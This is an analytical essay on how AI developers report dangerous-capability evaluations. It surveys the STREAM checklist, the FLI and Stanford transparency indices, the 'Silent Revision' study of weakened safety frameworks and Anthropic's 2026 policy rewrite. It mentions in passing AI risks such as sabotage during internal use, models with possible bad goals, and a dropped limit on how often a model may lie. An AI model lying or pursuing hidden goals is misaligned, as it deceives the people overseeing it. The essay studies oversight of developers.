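For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum standard and one point for meeting a stricter one. To earn half a point on the criterion about ruling an ability in or out, the report must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence either way. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly and state whether the developer chose them before or after running the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 left out that last detail for its uplift trial.

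Some details could help an attacker. A developer can leave these out without losing credit if the report confirms that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and includes that party's statement vouching for them. Readers then don't have to rely on the company's word alone. In sample questions, the developer can black out the dangerous parts as long as readers can still tell how hard the questions are.

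Graders ignore anything that isn't in the model report. For example, a company gets no credit for the experts' average score on a test if that score appears only in the test designers' paper. The rule makes sense because few readers will look up a dozen papers to interpret one report.

The first version of STREAM does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. It therefore leaves out the trial in which Opus 4 came closest to its biology threshold.

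### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). They picked these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

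Two analysts independently graded most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, but only one first graded the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three researchers then discussed every grade and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered its objections before finalizing the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but were not neutral about whether the criteria were the right ones.

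The study counts 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as human or automated marking of a test. Of the 23, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met by any report, even partly.

These totals overstate how well the reports did, because they combine the best parts of all three. On individual tests, each report scored much lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

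The companies often omitted different details about similar tests. For example, all three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google reported margins of error and no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have added the missing information in a sentence or two.

Google's report gave no human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who answered a harder version of the test. Google could still have been right that the model was below its alert threshold in biology, since written tests miss practical skill, but readers couldn't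 tell from the report that its conclusion depended on this argument.

Three of the gaps common to all the reports matter most near a threshold.

- No report included a sample question. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these tested the recall of facts or the planning of an attack.
- No report fully described its elicitation. In an invented example from the STREAM paper, the same model scores 47 per cent under standard conditions and 64 per cent with better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts. A difference of that size could easily decide a finding.
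- No report specified what evidence would have falsified its conclusion, meaning what results would have led the company to the opposite one.

Anthropic came fairly close to meeting the falsification criterion because it gave thresholds for many of its individual tests. But it didn't explain how many thresholds, or which ones, a model would have to cross to change the company's overall finding. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but kept them private. The STREAM paper shows how a report could specify what would change the overall finding. Its invented company tells the British and American AI institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if the model meets three of five conditions, such as beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks or improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

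These reports are now about a year and a half old, and all three companies have since released much more capable models. Nobody seems to have published a STREAM assessment of a later report. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, so their results shouldn't be used to grade the companies today.

### How the format of a question can hide progress

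In the virology test, models have to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI tested o3 in the single-choice format, where the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and later used it to test o3 and its predecessor, o1.

| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% |

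OpenAI's figures suggest that o3 was no better at virology than o1. On SecureBio's figures, it was a good deal better.

A simplified model illustrates how this can happen. Suppose each question lists five statements and the model judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. It gets the question right only if it judges all five correctly, which happens with probability $q^5$. A score of 35 per cent then corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.81, and a score of 44 per cent to about 0.85. Raising $q$ by about four percentage points adds nine points to the score, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong.

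A single-choice question is easier because the model only has to find the most likely answer, sometimes by elimination or from clues in the wording, so two models with different knowledge can get the same score. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the single-choice version may already have reached their ceiling, at 59 per cent. That seems low, but McCaslin and colleagues mention other biology tests on which models levelled off well below 100 per cent, which suggests errors in the questions.

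Suppose the company behind Heron had announced that a score of 50 per cent in the harder format would indicate the dangerous ability. Someone who knew that its last two models had scored 35 and 44 per cent in that format would guess that the next would score about 53 and cross the line, while someone who had seen only the easier format, where both scored 59 per cent, would expect no change. A company that relied on the flat scores could easily conclude that it had years to build safeguards when it had only one model generation.

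OpenAI did not necessarily do anything wrong, since it disclosed its use of single choice and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the two rows of the table are not strictly comparable. OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended questions in a different test to make it harder. The STREAM paper also credits the o3 report with stating how long OpenAI expected the model to remain below the threshold.

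A grader with a checklist could not have found the hidden progress in April 2025, because the report disclosed its format and there was no recommendation to compare it with. SecureBio found it by rerunning the test. SecureBio can now publish such results in its own reports, separately from the developers. It has released reports on models it tested before launch, including GPT-5.5, and plans to release more when that would help transparency.

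### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more companies than STREAM, which examines a few tests closely, but in less detail. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

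The risk assessment domain is the closest to reporting quality. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. The table lists each company's grade in this domain alongside the biology finding from the institute's evidence.

| Company and model | Risk assessment | Published biology finding |
|---|---|---|
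| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Not confident either way on known weapons, so strong protections; below the threshold for novel weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | High, below Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Below the alert threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Test scores but no risk level |
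| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | No details of any evaluation |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | None |
| Mistral, Large 3 | F | None |

Meta's reporting has improved from Llama 4, for which it gave no classification, to Muse Spark, for which it published both a finding and its reasons. xAI published scores without the conclusion they were supposed to support, so nobody could check whether the conclusion followed from the scores.

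OpenAI's entry may show progress on falsification. According to the institute's evidence, GPT-5.5 scored below thresholds OpenAI had set in advance on the tests most relevant to the Critical capability level. If OpenAI also published those thresholds and explained how it would combine them, its report would do something none of the spring 2025 reports did.

The reviewers criticized even the three leading companies. They found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations, and that none had run an uplift trial on the model the index graded. The second finding depends on what counts as a trial of that model. In its evidence for Google, the institute mentions preliminary results from an uplift trial in a real laboratory, although its source is a report on the previous Gemini model.

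The overall grades are a poor guide to reporting quality because they also cover watermarking, military work and whistleblower protection. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but a company could reasonably refuse and still write excellent reports. The index also gives OpenAI's overall grade inconsistently, as C in its table and C+ in its text.

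### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to energy use. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so it overlaps with the STREAM study.

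The two studies found similar gaps. Companies ran many evaluations but described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may do well by remembering the answers, which would make it look more dangerous than it is in a dangerous-capability evaluation. A company near a threshold could therefore have a good reason to disclose the overlap.

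The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the new edition changed the indicators and raised the bar for several of them. The set of companies also changed, so the lower average doesn't by itself show that companies became much more secretive. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing something they used to disclose. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

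The scores also depend on who wrote the report. Seven companies wrote their own disclosure reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Some of that difference reflects greater disclosure, because a company that writes its own report may publish facts that nobody outside the company knew. But a low score may also mean that a company didn't take part.

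IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, although it was not among the companies that METR listed as having a published safety framework. DeepSeek scored in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet the Future of Life Institute's panel later gave it an F for risk assessment. The two indices covered different DeepSeek models, but the larger reason for the discrepancy is probably that most of the 100 indicators are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The few indicators on evaluation, rather than the total, are the relevant measure of how well a company reports a result near a biology threshold.

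### What companies could object to

Reed and colleagues consider why companies might have left out the seven missing items. Published sample questions might reveal dangerous information or end up in another model's training data. A full account of elicitation might help attackers or give away commercial secrets. A company that weighs many kinds of evidence together may also find it hard to specify in advance which combination would change its conclusion.

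The first two objections are weaker than they look, because STREAM accepts redacted questions and lets an outsider vouch for the rest. The third is more serious and resembles Anthropic's case against fixing tests in advance. The researchers therefore ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer may later revise if it explains the change.

Companies have stronger grounds to object to the indices. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so a company with a C+ can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or were split between A and F. It also can't tell which indicators lowered its grade the most.

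### Reports that are missing or late

The STREAM study considered only companies that had published enough to grade. It noted that some others had released flagship models with no report, or with very little on chemical and biological tests. A company that published nothing was therefore left out of the study, though it might have received poor grades if it had published a poor report.

An index avoids this problem by choosing companies first and then looking for their reports. This let the Future of Life Institute report that, as of 3 June 2026, it had found no biology or cyber evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. In late 2025, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly reported that xAI had disclosed nothing about the risks of Grok 3 or the steps it took to reduce them. xAI did publish test scores for Grok 4.1.

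It is still hard to tell from an index whether a report is missing or just late. DeepSeek released V4 after the institute had selected its companies on 11 April, so the model had been out for less than eight weeks at the evidence cutoff. A report published in July would have come too late to count, and DeepSeek would have received the same F as if it had never written one.

STREAM has a criterion on how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch, but none on when the report was published. A company could launch a model in January, publish its report in June and still get full marks. Graders could easily fix this by recording the launch and publication dates next to the score.

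A developer can publish its report on time but finish testing late. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Their results could still inform the public release, but some of the risks in the frameworks, such as sabotage, can arise from internal use.

### Whether longer reports score higher

Nobody seems to have tested whether longer reports simply score higher. There is reason to doubt it for a single evaluation, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. A company could therefore gain several points by adding the number of questions, the experts' average and the margin of error, but could add fifty pages of charts without gaining any.

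A report's length matters more when graders credit a company with its best performance on any test. Suppose each test in a report has a 30 per cent chance of meeting some criterion, independently of the others. A report on three tests then has a 66 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, and a report on six tests has an 88 per cent chance, even though the second company describes its tests no more carefully. Averaging over tests avoids this, but it can lower a company's score for including a minor test that it describes only briefly.

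Adding up the points also has the problem of treating every criterion as equally important. A report gets as many points for stating the number of questions as for stating what would have changed its conclusion. If Heron is two points below a threshold, the company could leave out its elicitation methods and what would have changed its conclusion and still get a high total, even though readers need both to judge the finding.

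Graders' judgement also affects the scores. STREAM's designers tested a draft with five people on two reports and then clarified the wording, but the researchers who applied the finished version still thought reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Under STREAM, developers who use human markers should report how closely the markers agreed. The 2025 study gives no such figure for its own graders, so a difference of one or two criteria between companies is weak evidence of a real difference in reporting quality.

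### Writing to the checklist

A developer that knows the criteria can write its report to satisfy them. Graders often want this, since readers benefit from seeing experts' scores even if a company added them only to gain a point. STREAM uses concrete questions to try to keep superficial answers from earning credit. For example, a criterion might be whether anyone independently checked a test's answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was made.

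A company can satisfy some criteria without doing better work. It can get full credit by briefly explaining why it never compared its automated marker with human markers, or why it never tried the test under different conditions. This makes sense for a standard that grades reporting, but a high score doesn't show that the company tested thoroughly.

The falsification criterion also has a loophole. To get the minimum credit, a company must describe results that would have changed its conclusion. It could write this description after seeing the scores, choosing conditions that its model fell well short of meeting. For full credit, the report must state whether the company registered its interpretation in advance, and an honest "no" might satisfy the literal wording. Graders could close the loophole by giving full credit only if, before testing, the company published its conditions or gave them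 to someone who could confirm the date.

A developer can also try to avoid the rules altogether. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, anticipates that authors might avoid extra requirements by not claiming to have found a dangerous ability. It would therefore apply them to any paper that reports a test for certain abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, whatever the result. Authors could still avoid the requirements by leaving the test out of the paper, so the rule gives them some reason to report less unless somebody also requires the test.

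### Complete reports that are wrong

STREAM states that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe. The Future of Life Institute is similarly limited because it can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Suppose Heron's report meets all the criteria that apply to it, so a grader gives it full marks. It lists the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the experts' scores and the conditions that would have changed the finding. But unknown to the company, a software fault cut off Heron's longer answers, and the automated marker scored them as wrong. The company reports 41 per cent when the true figure is 58 per cent, above its line of 50, so the finding is false.

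Real reports contain errors of this kind, such as the miscount in Anthropic's employee survey and the fivefold threshold in its Opus 4 uplift trial. Anthropic would have scored points on a checklist for including both figures.

A complete report makes such errors easier to catch. If Heron's report included sample answers, a reader might notice that they stopped mid-sentence. If it named the test and the settings, SecureBio or a government institute might rerun the test and get 58 per cent. A high score therefore means outsiders have a better chance of finding a mistake, if somebody with the right skills and access looks.

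## How the standards themselves are revised

Suppose the company behind Heron has promised in its framework to run a trial with novices before every release. It then changes the text to promise a trial "where appropriate", and its report on the next model doesn't include one. The company has broken no promise because the report meets the current framework, and only someone who kept the old version can tell that the standard dropped between the two models.

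Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since models and tests change quickly. But readers need to be able to find out what changed in order to judge the reports. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to measure whether they can.

### Counting the changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment here is any statement in which the company takes on a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may".

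A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording or renumbering alone is not material.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about that change. The question had three possible answers.

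- Announced: the account identifies the change and its direction. Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partly announced: the account points to the commitment, or to its type, without explaining what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
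- Silent: the account doesn't identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation survives in version 2, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this.

If a revision contains $M$ material changes, of which $P$ are partly announced and $S$ are silent, the silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

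$$\text{strict} = \frac{S+P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}.$$

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes when it moved its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. It announced 14, partly announced 10 and did not announce 3. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (3 + 10) ÷ 27, or 0.48. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11.

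These are the lowest rates among the eight revisions that a company explained only in prose or in a list of changes. Even so, DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten commitments it strengthened but none of the six it weakened. Someone who relied on its list of changes would have thought the revision was stricter than it was.

### What Zhu found

The table shows the eight revisions for which the company published some account. The last column leaves out newly added commitments.

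| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken, remove or relocate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
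| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Overall, 64 per cent of the material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30 per cent on the lenient one. About a third were silent only on the strict reading, because the company had indicated roughly where something changed without identifying the change.

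xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. In its June 2026 edition, it replaced its limit on how often a model may lie on the MASK benchmark, one of the few plain numbers in any framework, with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48 per cent.

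Companies were also less likely to disclose weakening a commitment than strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is that people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and overlook the rest, which would omit weakenings and strengthenings at similar rates. The other is that organisations talk about what they add and keep quiet about what they loosen. Zhu thinks the figures fit the second better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

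The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, under which companies completely left out 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings. They were more likely to mention the topic without giving the direction of the change when they had weakened a standard. This is still a problem for readers, but a milder one than omitting the change.

Longer accounts of revisions weren't much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and fully announced only 28 of 86 material changes, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 took 358 words and fully announced 14 of 27. Accounts with more separate items tended to announce a larger share of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most reliable account is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic has published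 redlines for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these redlines and found that it showed all five material changes in that revision, including two that the company's prose accounts had not fully announced.

The strict rate was 60 per cent for revisions made before California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for those made after. This is very weak evidence that the law failed, because the two groups of revisions come from different sets of companies. Only Anthropic and DeepMind are in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, and DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 per cent.

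Some changes don't come with a new version number. Zhu found nine files that a company had replaced without changing the label. Meta, for example, narrowed the scope of its whole framework in March 2025 by deleting a few words, but both texts are called version 1.1.

### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 found one mistake. When new runs of the model produced some different results, Zhu re-examined 249 rows.

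The re-examination hardly changed the strict rate of 67 per cent, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53 to about 30 per cent, because many changes that had seemed unannounced turned out to be partly announced. The lenient rate evidently depends heavily on how generously someone reads a vague changelog.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The models agreed almost completely with Zhu about which changes were material, but agreement on whether the company had announced them was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. All the coders were Claude models, so they may share blind spots, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. An independent human coder would be the most useful addition.

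The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company rewrites a section with ten commitments and describes the rewrite in one sentence, that can count as ten changes it didn't fully announce. Counted by section, the strict rate falls to 49 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured how well banks or hospitals announce changes to their own rules, so there is no baseline for the rates. The study is good evidence that readers can't rely on companies' summaries, but much weaker evidence that AI companies are unusually secretive.

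### A research threshold that lost its number

In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the model has to have "been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

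Zhu emphasises the removal of the number. Although it was only an example, outsiders could hold DeepMind to it. If progress had doubled, the company could hardly have denied that this was "substantial". Without the number or the dates, DeepMind can choose both how large an increase counts and which period to compare it with.

The removal of "can" may matter more. The old wording covered any model able to speed up research that much, so DeepMind could in principle have identified one before putting it to work. The new wording requires the speed-up to have already happened, which delays the warning a threshold is supposed to give. DeepMind could reply that the new wording is clearer in one respect, because past use is easier to establish than ability.

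### The promise to define the next level

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to define ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the policy no longer included this promise and still didn't define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board has to approve revisions.

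Anthropic had dropped the promise, as alleged, but had not done so quietly. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. The article was later corrected to note that Anthropic's website linked to a document discussing the change, although the site's main list of versions didn't mention the change.

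Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 in time depends on whether the definition had to include tests and protections as well as capabilities. Anthropic's policy at the launch described the abilities that would call for stronger protections, such as substantially helping a state weapons programme. It did not include the warning tests that the company had promised in 2023, and it left the details of the protections to "a future update". Anthropic nonetheless reported that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4. It could do so without specifying the protections, but without preset tests, readers had no agreed way to check the finding.

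Anthropic made a less noticed revision on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public product than through theft. The revision made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it, though the company published its reason and a redline, and its argument may be right. A measure of what developers fail to disclose would miss this problem, because Anthropic announced the change.

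### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible, it would withdraw the model and, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The company expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

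In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped these promises. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but now promises to delay only in a few situations that depend on its competitors.

The old pledge was always conditional. GovAI notes that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. That exception was in a footnote, and many people had taken the pledge as binding.

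In return, Anthropic added two kinds of document. It would publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report would explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals with dates, such as having excellent internal testing of its safeguards by January 2027. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will "openly grade" its progress toward them.

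Some of the smaller changes affect what later reports have to cover. Under version 2.2, Anthropic kept a list of abilities that might need stronger protections, and its only entry was carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic removed the list without mentioning this in its account of the revision. GovAI found no explanation for dropping the cyber category, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, guesses that the models would have passed every test.

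Anthropic also removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, leaving only the higher one for a dramatic acceleration of research. If a model had reached the old threshold, the company would have had to give readers an argument that it had reduced the risks from the model's possible bad goals to an acceptable level. It removed the threshold in the same month that it reported growing difficulty in ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it.

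### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason, which also underlies its clauses on competitors, was that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. It would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive gave TIME the same reason, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

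GovAI reports a second reason, which is directly relevant to report quality. A company has a strong incentive not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding could force it to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted some of the blame for the disappointment. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people could easily have taken it for a binding promise to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In the comments, one critic recalled Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another argued that a promise to pause is not a promise if the company can change it whenever it would apply. A defender answered that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and that few critics had specified who promised them what.

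Zvi objects that each company would decide for itself whether it had made the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic now recommends, and that a company that badly wants to release a model can probably persuade itself. He also notes that the new policy sets no condition that must be met before release. On Anthropic's point about incentives, he relays the reply that if the company can't trust itself to measure an ability honestly when a pause is at stake, its experiment in self-regulation has failed. He gives Anthropic some credit for admitting the problem.

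### Retreat or correction

The weakening of these frameworks can be read as a retreat under competition or as the correction of promises that turned out not to work. For Anthropic's promise to pause, the two readings are largely the same, because the company itself says competition made the promise unworkable. Whether the retreat was justified remains in dispute. GovAI's preference for honesty over promises that a company won't keep seems right as far as it goes. But Anthropic gave up the promise before any competitor had tested it, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

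Correction is a more convincing explanation for many of the technical changes. The early frameworks had no precedent, and ambitious first attempts usually need loosening more often than tightening. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed a draft of version 3.0, as saying that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

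The timing of the revisions suggests retreat more than correction. If a company were only correcting mistakes, it would presumably find some of them while its models were still far from the threshold. But Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before applying it, and removed a research threshold just as crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. These are only two cases from one company, though, and the timing could be innocent, since people often discover that a rule is badly written when they first have to use it.

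If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's findings, as its argument about incentives implies, its reports should have become franker once the threat was gone. There is some sign of this in its November stock market filing, where it admitted that it might soon reach its research threshold. But in August it had said that it didn't believe its models had crossed that threshold, and METR later thought it plausible that they already had.

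A company could make its motives for changing its thresholds easier to judge by reporting on its next model or two under both the old and the new ones. This would take little extra work, because the company already has the tests. Readers could then see whether the old rule would have stopped a harmless model, which would support the view that the change was a correction, or whether the company removed the rule just before it would have applied.

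## What theory and other industries say about strict standards without enforcement

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it argued that a company will avoid a finding that could force it to pause. That argument applies to any firm that reports on itself. Economists have studied such firms for decades, and other industries have tried strict rules with and without enforcement. None of this work concerns AI, but some of it has strengths that the evidence on AI developers lacks, such as samples of thousands of firms, measurements that the firms didn't make themselves and, in one case, random assignment.

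### Silence as bad news

According to one theory, nobody needs to force companies to report. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if companies can prove what they know, and readers know the companies have this information, even companies with bad results disclose them. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose many developers have tested their models for safety, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score. If nobody publishes, readers assume every model scored the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Readers then know that the silent developers scored below 50 and assume a score of 25 for each, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very lowest scores are silent, and readers know that silence indicates such a score.

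Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how unravelling fails when readers aren't sure that a company has any evidence. If only three quarters of the developers ran the test, and the rest can't prove that they didn't, unravelling stops at a score of about 33. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other half scored below 33, with an average of about 17. Readers therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 33, and no developer with a lower score gains by publishing.

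Readers of model reports are often in this position. If a report on Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, doesn't mention a biology test, the company may never have run it. A developer could remove the doubt by publishing a list of planned tests before it has any results.

Unravelling also requires readers to notice when a developer leaves out a result and to agree on which results are bad news. A high cyber rating may alarm a government but attract a customer, as with GPT-6 Cyber, so it isn't always clear which result a developer would want to hide.

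### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that companies can prove their claims. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a speaker who can't prove a claim and would like the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth.

In a simple version of their model, a developer knows its AI system's risk, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and wants readers to believe a figure 10 points lower. It can't credibly report an exact number, because readers would add 10 to it, so the developer would subtract 20, and so on. The most it can credibly convey is whether the risk is above or below 70. Readers who hear "low" assume 35, and readers who hear "high" assume 85. At a true risk of exactly 70, the developer would like them to believe 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 70 the risk is on.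 If it wanted readers to believe a figure 25 points too low, it couldn't credibly tell them anything.

On this view, a phrase like "very low" may be about as precise as a finding can usefully be when no one can check it. Requiring a company to publish a more exact figure helps only if someone can test that figure.

### What an honest finding costs

A small model, with invented numbers, shows why a stricter threshold might not improve reports. Let $K$ be what it costs a company to find that its model has crossed a threshold, in delay, safeguards and lost sales. The company could instead shade the report, meaning that it puts the model below the threshold when an honest reading would put it above. Let $p$ be the chance that someone catches this and $F$ what the company then loses. If the company cares only about money, it shades when

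$$K > pF.$$

With $K = 50$ and $F = 200$ (millions of dollars, say), shading pays until $p$ reaches 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25.

Suppose $p$ is 0.1, so the expected penalty is 20, and the company's next ten models will score 10, 20 and so on up to 100 on a danger scale. With a threshold of 80, three models cross it, and the company has a motive to shade three reports. Lowering the threshold to 50 imposes $K$ on six models without changing $p$, so the company has a motive to shade six reports.

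But $K$ can fall once a company has built its safeguards. An honest finding might then cost it only 10, and a $p$ of 0.05 would be enough to keep it honest. This would fit the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI each made their first precautionary classification in biology when they had safeguards ready.

Even without a regulator, $p$ is not zero. Employees can leak, customers can rerun tests, and a developer with a reputation for false reports may lose contracts and staff. These checks work better against a false number than against a generous reading of "meaningful", so a strict threshold may raise $p$ if it is exact, but not if it is merely low.

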